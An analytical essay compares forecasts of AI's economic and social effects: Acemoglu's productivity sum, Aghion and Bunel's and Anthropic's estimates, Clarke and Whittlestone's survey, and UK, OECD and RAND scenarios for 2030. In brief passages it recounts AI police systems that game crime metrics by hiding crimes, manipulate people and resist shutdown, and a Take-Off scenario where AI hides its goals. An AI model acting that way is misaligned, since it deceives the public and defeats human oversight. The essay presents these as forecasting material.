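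It is also unclear what would change their minds. In their guide, they write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. But a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. No model has yet met the employee standard in Epoch's tests of staff work, though an assistant could be useful without meeting it.

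### Declining the question

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a period in which AI is much more advanced than today, but not a world in which AI can do every task. They write "We do not know" about what comes after that period. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity. When the AI 2027 team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within the team's own worldview.

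"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will keep finding new tasks as machines take over old ones. But new tasks will keep people in work only while people learn them better than machines do. Strong AGI, as the joint statement defines it, would learn them at least as well as people.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to describe a world in which AI can do every human task, so its advice doesn't depend on when that world might arrive. A hospital manager can act on the warning about the sepsis tool now, and researchers can check within a few years whether reliability is still improving slowly. The paper's account also depends on far fewer uncertain steps than a detailed scenario does.

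Some decisions have effects beyond the period that Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to describe. A pension scheme that takes contributions from a 25-year-old in 2026 may still be paying her in 2090. They expect people to be better able to prepare for later changes once the scenario in their paper has arrived. This assumes that people will still have enough influence then to change course, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

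## Estimating effects task by task and field by field

Some researchers start from limited AI instead of imagining machines that can do everything. Economists have added up the savings on tasks that AI can already help with, though even these estimates differ more than tenfold for a single decade. Two Cambridge researchers, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, have worked through AI's possible long-term effects one field at a time.

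### Acemoglu's sum

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem. When a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the task's share of GDP multiplied by the saving. If payroll work makes up 1 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more from the same inputs. For many tasks, the savings add up:

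$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of GDP, and $c_i$ is the fraction of its cost that AI saves. The theorem assumes firms already divide their spending sensibly among tasks. Small changes in that division gain them almost nothing, so only the direct saving counts.

Acemoglu builds his estimate from four numbers:

- Language models could significantly speed up tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP.
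- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. This figure comes from a study of computer vision in American companies.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task, the average of a 14 percent gain among customer service staff and a 40 percent gain in professional writing.
- Labour makes up about 53 percent of the cost of the affected tasks. AI doesn't save on the rest.

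The first two numbers give a task share of 4.6 percent, and the last two give a saving of 14.4 percent. The gain over ten years is therefore

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66 percent. In an economy the size of America's, that would be worth about \$200 billion a year by the end of the decade. An April 2024 draft used a labour share of 57 percent and got 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, warns readers not to mistake this for an annual figure, since it comes to only 0.07 percent a year.

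Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The studies he uses tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. In the draft, allowing for the smaller savings lowered the gain to less than 0.55 percent.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Their main estimate is

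$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times his. The larger share of exposed tasks triples the result, the larger share of profitable ones roughly doubles it, and the larger saving adds about half again.

Their case is strongest on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent was the share of computer vision tasks worth automating at the prices of the time, so using it for a decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If costs fell by about 22 percent a year, the share would reach 50 percent in ten years, and if they halved every year, it would reach 80 percent. The price of a given level of AI performance has lately fallen faster than either of those rates.

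The case for 60 percent exposure is weaker. That figure comes from a study of the abilities that occupations require, whereas Acemoglu's comes from a study of tasks. Aghion and Bunel concede that the 60 percent isn't a share of GDP. It is too high if a whole job counts as exposed when AI can help with only half of it.

Using the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable for each input, Aghion and Bunel get a range from the formula of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. For comparison, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. The increase would be 0.8 points a year if AI matched the American computer boom around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched European electrification in the 1920s.

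*Estimating productivity gains*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used 100,000 conversations from the company's own customers. From each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of American wages, counted no gain for tasks it hadn't observed, and assumed that everyone would be using AI for the observed tasks within ten years. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

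| Estimate | Share of tasks affected, by value | Labour saving on those tasks | Extra TFP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 30% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | about 11% (implied) | 80% | 1.1 points |

Anthropic's task share is smaller than Aghion and Bunel's, so its higher total comes from the size of the saving and from how the calculation treats it. Anthropic enters the saving as the logarithm of the speed-up. For small savings this makes almost no difference, since a 5 percent saving becomes 0.051. But an 80 percent saving means working five times as fast, and

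$$\ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

is twice as large as 0.80. Entering 0.80 instead would have roughly halved the result.

The right version depends on how easily people can use more of the faster task. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week, spends eight of them planning lessons, and can now plan five times as fast. The same work then takes her 33.6 hours. If each lesson still needs the same planning and class time, she could teach 19 percent more in 40 hours. The logarithmic formula gives about 38 percent, which would be right only if much more planning could make up for less time in class.

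### Checking the savings

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose real durations were known. They correlated with the real times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (0.44 versus 0.50). But Claude saw only the conversations, so its estimates of time saved left out work done elsewhere, such as an hour a lawyer spent checking a contract that Claude drafted in five minutes. Controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings than Claude estimated, ranging from 56 percent to below zero, meaning that AI slowed people down, although many of these trials tested older models.

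In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and got 1.8 points again. It then multiplied each saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task, which lowered the figure to 1.2 points for its chat service and 1.0 for software that businesses had connected to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* is nearly right about the business figure, but the chat figure fell by a third.

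Even the corrected figures may be too high, because a failed attempt also takes time. If an attempt takes a fifth of the usual time and works two times out of three, multiplying the time saved by the success rate gives a saving of 53 percent. But a worker who has to redo the task by hand after each failure saves only 47 percent. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they think it can do, so its success rate would probably be lower on the rest of their work. The estimates could also be too low, because they assume that AI won't improve for ten years, which looks very unlikely.

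Software gives some idea of how much of a saving on one task reaches the finished product. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, software releases rose about a quarter as much as coding activity on the logarithmic scale, and downloads did not rise to match. Software developers account for 19 percent of Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 points a year, or about 0.34 points. If only a quarter of that gain reached customers, the developers' contribution would be less than 0.09 points.

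We can't yet tell from national statistics which estimate is closest. Imas, who keeps a running review of the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, says it is too early for coding agents to have a visible effect on them. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year might never be visible, because measured TFP growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next. An extra point every year would be much easier to detect after a decade.

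### Which jobs, and whose

Estimates by task can also show which occupations AI could change most. Anthropic calculates how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully. A task that fills half the day and Claude gets right 70 percent of the time adds 35 percentage points to the total. This method ranks occupations differently than counting tasks does. Claude users had covered only two of the nine tasks in data entry, but one is reading documents and typing in what they contain, which is most of the job. Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes up most of the day.

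Radiologists rank high by this measure, but their numbers have grown, so a high score doesn't mean a job is about to disappear.

The effect on pay may depend on which tasks are left. Anthropic finds that AI tends to take over the parts of a job that need more education. Technical writers, for example, would lose the work of reviewing publications and keep tasks such as sketching illustrations. According to a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, more people could then do the job, so employment would rise and wages would fall. Property managers would lose routine record-keeping and keep negotiations, so the theory predicts that their employment would fall and their wages would rise. Anthropic warns that years of education are a poor measure of expertise. Wiring a circuit breaker, for example, needs little education by this measure but takes expertise to do safely.

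The clearest signs of harm so far are among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their study begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they aren't describing a general loss of jobs. AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, reports that the rate at which people of the same age found work in exposed occupations fell by 14 percent after ChatGPT came out.

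Some of this may have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and many exposed jobs are in that industry. But if firms are replacing beginners with AI, Hulten's formula counts the wages they save but not any later shortage of experienced workers. A company that hires no junior programmers in 2026 may have trouble finding senior ones in 2036, unless AI can do the senior job too by then.

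### Where the formula fails

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Suppose that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions and that AI makes a share $s$ of the cost disappear. The formula gives a gain of $s$. But each product now costs only $1-s$ as much to make, so the true gain is

$$\frac{1}{1-s}-1$$

If 4.6 percent of costs disappear, the formula gives a gain of 4.6 percent, close to the true gain of 4.8 percent. If half of all costs disappear, it gives 50 percent, when output actually doubles. At 90 percent of costs, it gives 90 percent, when output rises tenfold. If all costs disappeared, the formula would give only a doubling, although nothing in the example would limit output. Acemoglu's method therefore works for the small share of tasks he considers, but it greatly understates the gain as the share approaches one, where the difference between most tasks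 and all tasks has a large effect on output.

The formula also leaves out new tasks. A task that nobody does yet has no share of GDP, so it adds nothing to the sum, however valuable it later becomes. An economist using the formula in 1985 to estimate the value of computer networks could have counted cheaper post and telephone calls, but not web design or online shopping.

The formula can also miss much of the gain from automation if economists measure it too early. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm that automates gradually switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting cheaper. If it gets 5 percent cheaper each year relative to the worker, the saving after ten years is 40 percent, but economists measuring in the first year would find almost none of it.

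*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. It says AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields of research use large amounts of computing. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, but they say what difference it would make. Savings on existing tasks raise growth only until every firm has adopted AI, whereas faster discovery could raise it permanently. If AI's effect on research added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, the gain within seven years would exceed Acemoglu's estimate of AI's total effect over ten.

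Nobody knows how large this effect will be. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. They add that growth could disappoint because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out new firms that would put it to better use.

### Five fields over a century

Productivity estimates don't cover most of what people worry about. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) looks for effects that would still matter in about a hundred years. AI could have such effects by changing the risk of global catastrophe or human extinction, by locking in some feature of the world, such as a dictatorship, or by making life persistently better or worse, for example by ending disease. The survey draws on papers about AI's social effects and groups the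 findings into five fields: science, cooperation and conflict, power, knowledge, and values.

The paper's section on conflict shows how much this method can reveal about the effects of limited AI. It distinguishes between systems on the battlefield and systems that advise commanders from a distance. Two countries' automated border patrols might accidentally start firing at each other. A system that predicts attacks might give a false warning. Even if people still make every decision, automation could leave them less time to think.

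It is possible to put rough numbers on the false warning. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.000001+0.0001}\approx 1\%$$

In an invented example, a missile warning system gives a false alarm about once every 27 years. If officers recognise 99 out of 100 false alarms, they miss one about every 2,700 years. If faster weapons leave them so little time that they recognise only half, they miss one every 55 years, even though the warning system is just as accurate. The danger is real. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

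AI could also make countries readier to attack first. It might help one side find the other's hidden nuclear launch sites, or conceal who was behind an attack. A country whose military AI was powerful but easy to destroy would be tempted to use it before losing it. A country might also see an attack on data centres alone as a limited step.

Clarke and Whittlestone also consider how AI could help. Better translation might make it easier for countries to find common ground, and AI might help draft agreements under which each country disarms only if the others do. But they think more money and attention are going into the abilities that make conflict worse. They find it hard to see how autonomous weapons could plausibly cause a global catastrophe directly, and they value rules on such weapons partly as practice for governing more advanced AI.

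How these dangers would affect the next century is less certain. A nuclear war would have lasting effects, but a border clash might be forgotten within a generation. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that conflict also erodes the trust countries need to deal with other threats. This is plausible, but the effect is very hard to measure.

### Claims that need far more capable AI

Each field also contains a stronger claim that limited AI could not make true:

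| Field | A possible effect of limited AI | A claim that needs far more |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Finding the shapes of proteins | Automating the whole of research |
| Cooperation and conflict | A false warning of attack | AI that keeps commitments so reliably that countries stop wasting money on arms races |
| Power | Watching a minority with facial recognition | Labour's share of income near zero, or one group ruling the world |
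| Knowledge | Personalised persuasion | Reasoning about ethics and politics far beyond what people could otherwise achieve |
| Values | Pointing out bias in someone's moral reasoning | AI taking control of the future |

In science, for example, Clarke and Whittlestone list four ways AI could speed up progress. It could help scientists work faster, free other people to become scientists, make more money available for research, or do the research itself. The first three leave people in charge, and researchers can study them now. The fourth would have the most dramatic effects, but complete automation requires AI that can choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results. Working out the effects of complete automation still requires describing the transition to it, including how soon AI can do all of these tasks.

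The same thing happens with loss of control. Clarke and Whittlestone tell a version of Christiano's story, in which AI police systems learn to reduce reported crime and end up hiding crimes. They note that predictive policing software already has a milder form of this problem. A city can check for it by comparing police records with surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime. But the story ends with systems that manipulate the public and resist being switched off, and these surveys can't show whether future systems will be able to do that.

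The survey is also four years old, and some of its subjects have since become easier to test. Its example of a persuasion tool was a newspaper chatbot that helped people persuade others to get vaccinated against Covid-19. By 2026, researchers could test AI against champion debaters.

Both methods work best for particular uses of AI over the next several years. A finance ministry can use Hulten's formula to estimate a range for productivity growth up to about 2030, if it also tries inputs less favourable to its budget. A training college can use data on tasks to decide which courses to review first. A defence ministry could run the exercise to find out how many false warnings its officers catch when they have two minutes instead of ten.

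## Government scenarios for 2030

Governments have to set budgets, training places and security rules before anyone knows which predictions about AI are right. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five versions of 2030 to test their plans against, without estimating how likely each one is. The OECD has published similar scenarios, and researchers at RAND have described how to plan when forecasts disagree.

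### How the UK built its scenarios

The office made its first set in 2023. With the help of more than 70 experts, it chose five factors that were important and very uncertain. The two extremes of each factor give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The planners checked every outcome against every other and discarded the implausible combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

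The 2026 version has six factors, each scored from 1 to 5: how capable AI is, how many companies and countries have the best systems, how secure and controllable AI is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. Each scale covers the range the planners consider plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
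|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the five narratives. The charts and an annex differ from them by about a point in places.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall, and job losses stay mostly among junior staff doing routine work. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones. Cheap AI spreads further, more people lose their jobs, and AI helps criminals attack computer systems faster than defenders can protect them. In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, while people stay involved in most work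 and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, hides its goals and controls critical systems. The plot resembles that of *AI 2027*, and both include a leaked memo.

### Two economies with the same machines

In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies supply almost everyone with AI. AI costs much less than a worker, so firms that are slow to adopt it lose business to competitors. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower pay. Displaced workers spend less, profits flow abroad, income tax receipts fall and welfare costs rise. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and weak spending cancels almost all the growth that AI should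 have brought.

The AI in Augmented Growth has the same capability score and almost the same description. In this scenario, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people at work, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. Knowing exactly what AI could do in 2030 would therefore not be enough to predict which of these two economies to expect.

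The bleaker result depends on who receives the money that firms save. Suppose AI replaces a million British workers who each earned £40,000, and half of them find new jobs at £28,000. Their combined pay falls from £40 billion to £14 billion. If the firms produce as much as before and pay foreign suppliers $p$ billion pounds for the AI, they keep $40-p$. In billions of pounds, British income changes by

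$$(40-p)+14-40 = 14-p$$

If the AI costs £5,000 for each job it replaces, British income rises by £9 billion, but if it costs £30,000, income falls by £16 billion. The workers lose £26 billion in both cases. Since AI is cheap in this scenario, the economy shrinks only if profits also leave the country in other ways or the people who receive them spend little. In the Take-Off scenario, even more people lose their jobs, yet growth matches the post-war boom because owners buy luxuries and firms invest heavily. The Government Office for Science says more modelling of such effects is under way.

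### What changed after 2023

The earlier scenarios appeared in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which came out only in April 2025. Those scenarios treated job losses as part of adoption, but the planners have since separated the two, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

The planners renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn because they now think AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. They renamed "AI Wild West" as Open Frontier and cut its capability score from 3 to 1. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and they raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because mass job losses would require most firms to use AI. They merged two scenarios about advanced AI into Take-Off and cut its safety score from 4 to 1. They also added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. As a result, no new scenario has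 AI that is both far more capable than people and secure.

### The international scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four kinds of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, so it can describe systems that are strong in some and weak in others, such as a "Digital-Only AI". AGI and superintelligence are variants of the fastest scenario. Even in the main version of that scenario, robots mostly lag behind people unless developers built them for a particular job.

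The paper covers what AI could do by 2030 but leaves out most of the effects on jobs or politics. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four futures. They found too little evidence to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The slowest future, in which AI stays at about the level of October 2025, is already out of date because newer models have clearly passed that level. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level.

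*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI's abilities and risks for a group of governments. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, it uses the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people. The report discusses harms such as cyberattacks and disruption to labour markets, but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

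The UK report discusses consequences more than the other two do, but it is less clear about what counts as human-level AI. Its glossary defines AGI as human-level performance at "most" cognitive tasks, a level AI already reaches in the Augmented Growth scenario. An annex instead requires human-level performance at "any" cognitive task, and only the AI in Take-Off comes close to that. The office advises policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, because AI could transform society well before reaching it.

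These documents were not written independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The Safety Report took its scenarios from the OECD. The UK's AI Security Institute helped write the UK scenarios, and one of its researchers advised the OECD.

### RAND's advice and its triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several futures, including some that look unlikely. Language models drafted most of the study, including some citations to nonexistent papers that the researchers had to correct.

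Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that help in most futures, such as hiring technical experts, testing AI systems, tracking progress and keeping up international talks. The timing of other measures depends on the field. Governments should set security rules in response to what AI can do in tests, before companies sell it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, but governments need to build the system for delivering it years earlier. Sarma and colleagues concede that premature rules can favour large companies and that the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any spending. They also say that much of this preparation would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years.

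They suggest agreeing in advance on observable events that would make a government rethink its plans, and give two examples. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume slow progress:

- AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own.
- AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research.

It is hard to say whether AI has met the first by December 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is

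$$\log_2\frac{80}{16}\approx 2.3$$

doublings more. At one doubling every four months, AI would get there about nine months after METR's test in March, or around the end of 2026. At one every seven months, it would take until the middle of 2027. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so AI could pass this trigger without anyone being able to show it. Sarma and colleagues also don't say how often AI has to succeed, and half the time would be too little for most employers.

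By the closest published figure, AI had not met the second trigger. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. If that share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent in early 2027. But Claude was already writing most of the company's code, so someone who counted writing code as research could say that AI had passed 50 percent.

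Sarma and colleagues warn against using such events as trip wires for a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and reached other milestones, and none of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds can also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues' own indicators placed AI well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A government that reviewed its indicators once a year could have missed the whole change.

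### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A planner can compare policies across several futures without deciding which is most likely. Suppose a finance ministry is preparing for job losses. The invented figures below, in billions of pounds, include each policy's cost and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | AI progress slows | Jobs disappear gradually | Jobs disappear suddenly | Largest regret |
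|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Build a payment system in advance | 10 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Start large payments now | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

No policy is cheapest in every future. One common rule is to look at regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the same future. If $C(a,f)$ is the cost of policy $a$ in future $f$, its regret is

$$R(a,f)=C(a,f)-\min_b C(b,f)$$

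If jobs disappear suddenly, waiting costs £100 billion and the best policy costs £20 billion, so the regret from waiting is £80 billion. Building the payment system has the smallest worst-case regret, £20 billion, so the rule selects it.

Any of the three policies can be the best choice, depending on which futures the ministry considers. If it leaves out sudden job losses, the largest regret is £5 billion for waiting and £10 billion for building the system, so the ministry should wait. If it leaves out the slowdown, the largest regret is £10 billion for starting large payments and £20 billion for building the system, so the ministry should start paying now.

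### Limits of the scenarios and the planners' answers

In Take-Off, AI overtakes experts in 2029, so a narrative that stops in 2030 covers only about a year of life with such AI. None of the UK's five scenarios includes machines that can do every human task by 2030, because people still do much of the physical work. The office discusses large-scale automation of that work only in short outlooks to 2040. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will probably not be a consultant radiologist until about 2038, so health services need to plan well beyond 2030.

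The office replies that outcomes after 2030 are much more uncertain and that departments can extend the scenarios themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care has done so. Stopping at 2030 is reasonable for decisions that a government can soon reverse, but it leaves the hardest part of long-term planning to each department.

A short list of scenarios also has to leave out almost all the possible combinations, since six factors with five levels each give 15,625. A missing combination matters if it would change the decision. In every UK scenario with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The scenarios therefore omit very capable AI that spreads slowly, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A department that trained fewer staff because it expected AI to replace them could be badly short of people if adoption were slow.

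The planners acknowledge that capable AI might spread slowly. They say that their list is not exhaustive and that the real future will combine parts of several scenarios. They left out the UK government's own responses so that departments can test different ones. They also recommend exercises about surprises, such as all countries coming to support the same safety standards, but these help only if someone thinks of the right surprise. RAND's study mentions a long stagnation in AI but doesn't develop that scenario in detail.

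People who use scenarios published without probabilities still make judgements about how likely they are. The health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed highly capable AI, explaining that its main question was how the health system would use it. That may be sensible, but it leaves out both futures in which progress slows. In the ministry's table, leaving out the slowdown changed which policy was best. A reader who treats all five UK scenarios as equally likely also makes a judgement, giving Take-Off a 20 percent chance only because there are five scenarios.

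The Government Office for Science answers that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty this deep. Sarma and colleagues add that a 20 percent chance of some event tells a minister little about whether a policy would change that chance. Both points are fair, but even a rough probability can help. In the ministry's example, suppose gradual job losses have a 25 percent chance. Building the payment system then has a lower expected cost than waiting if the chance of sudden losses is above about 9 percent. Building costs £2.75 billion more on average than waiting if that chance is 5 percent, but £7.75 billion less if it is 20 percent. The ministry doesn't need an exact probability to see that building unnecessarily is a safer mistake than wrongly waiting, but it must believe sudden losses are more than a remote possibility.
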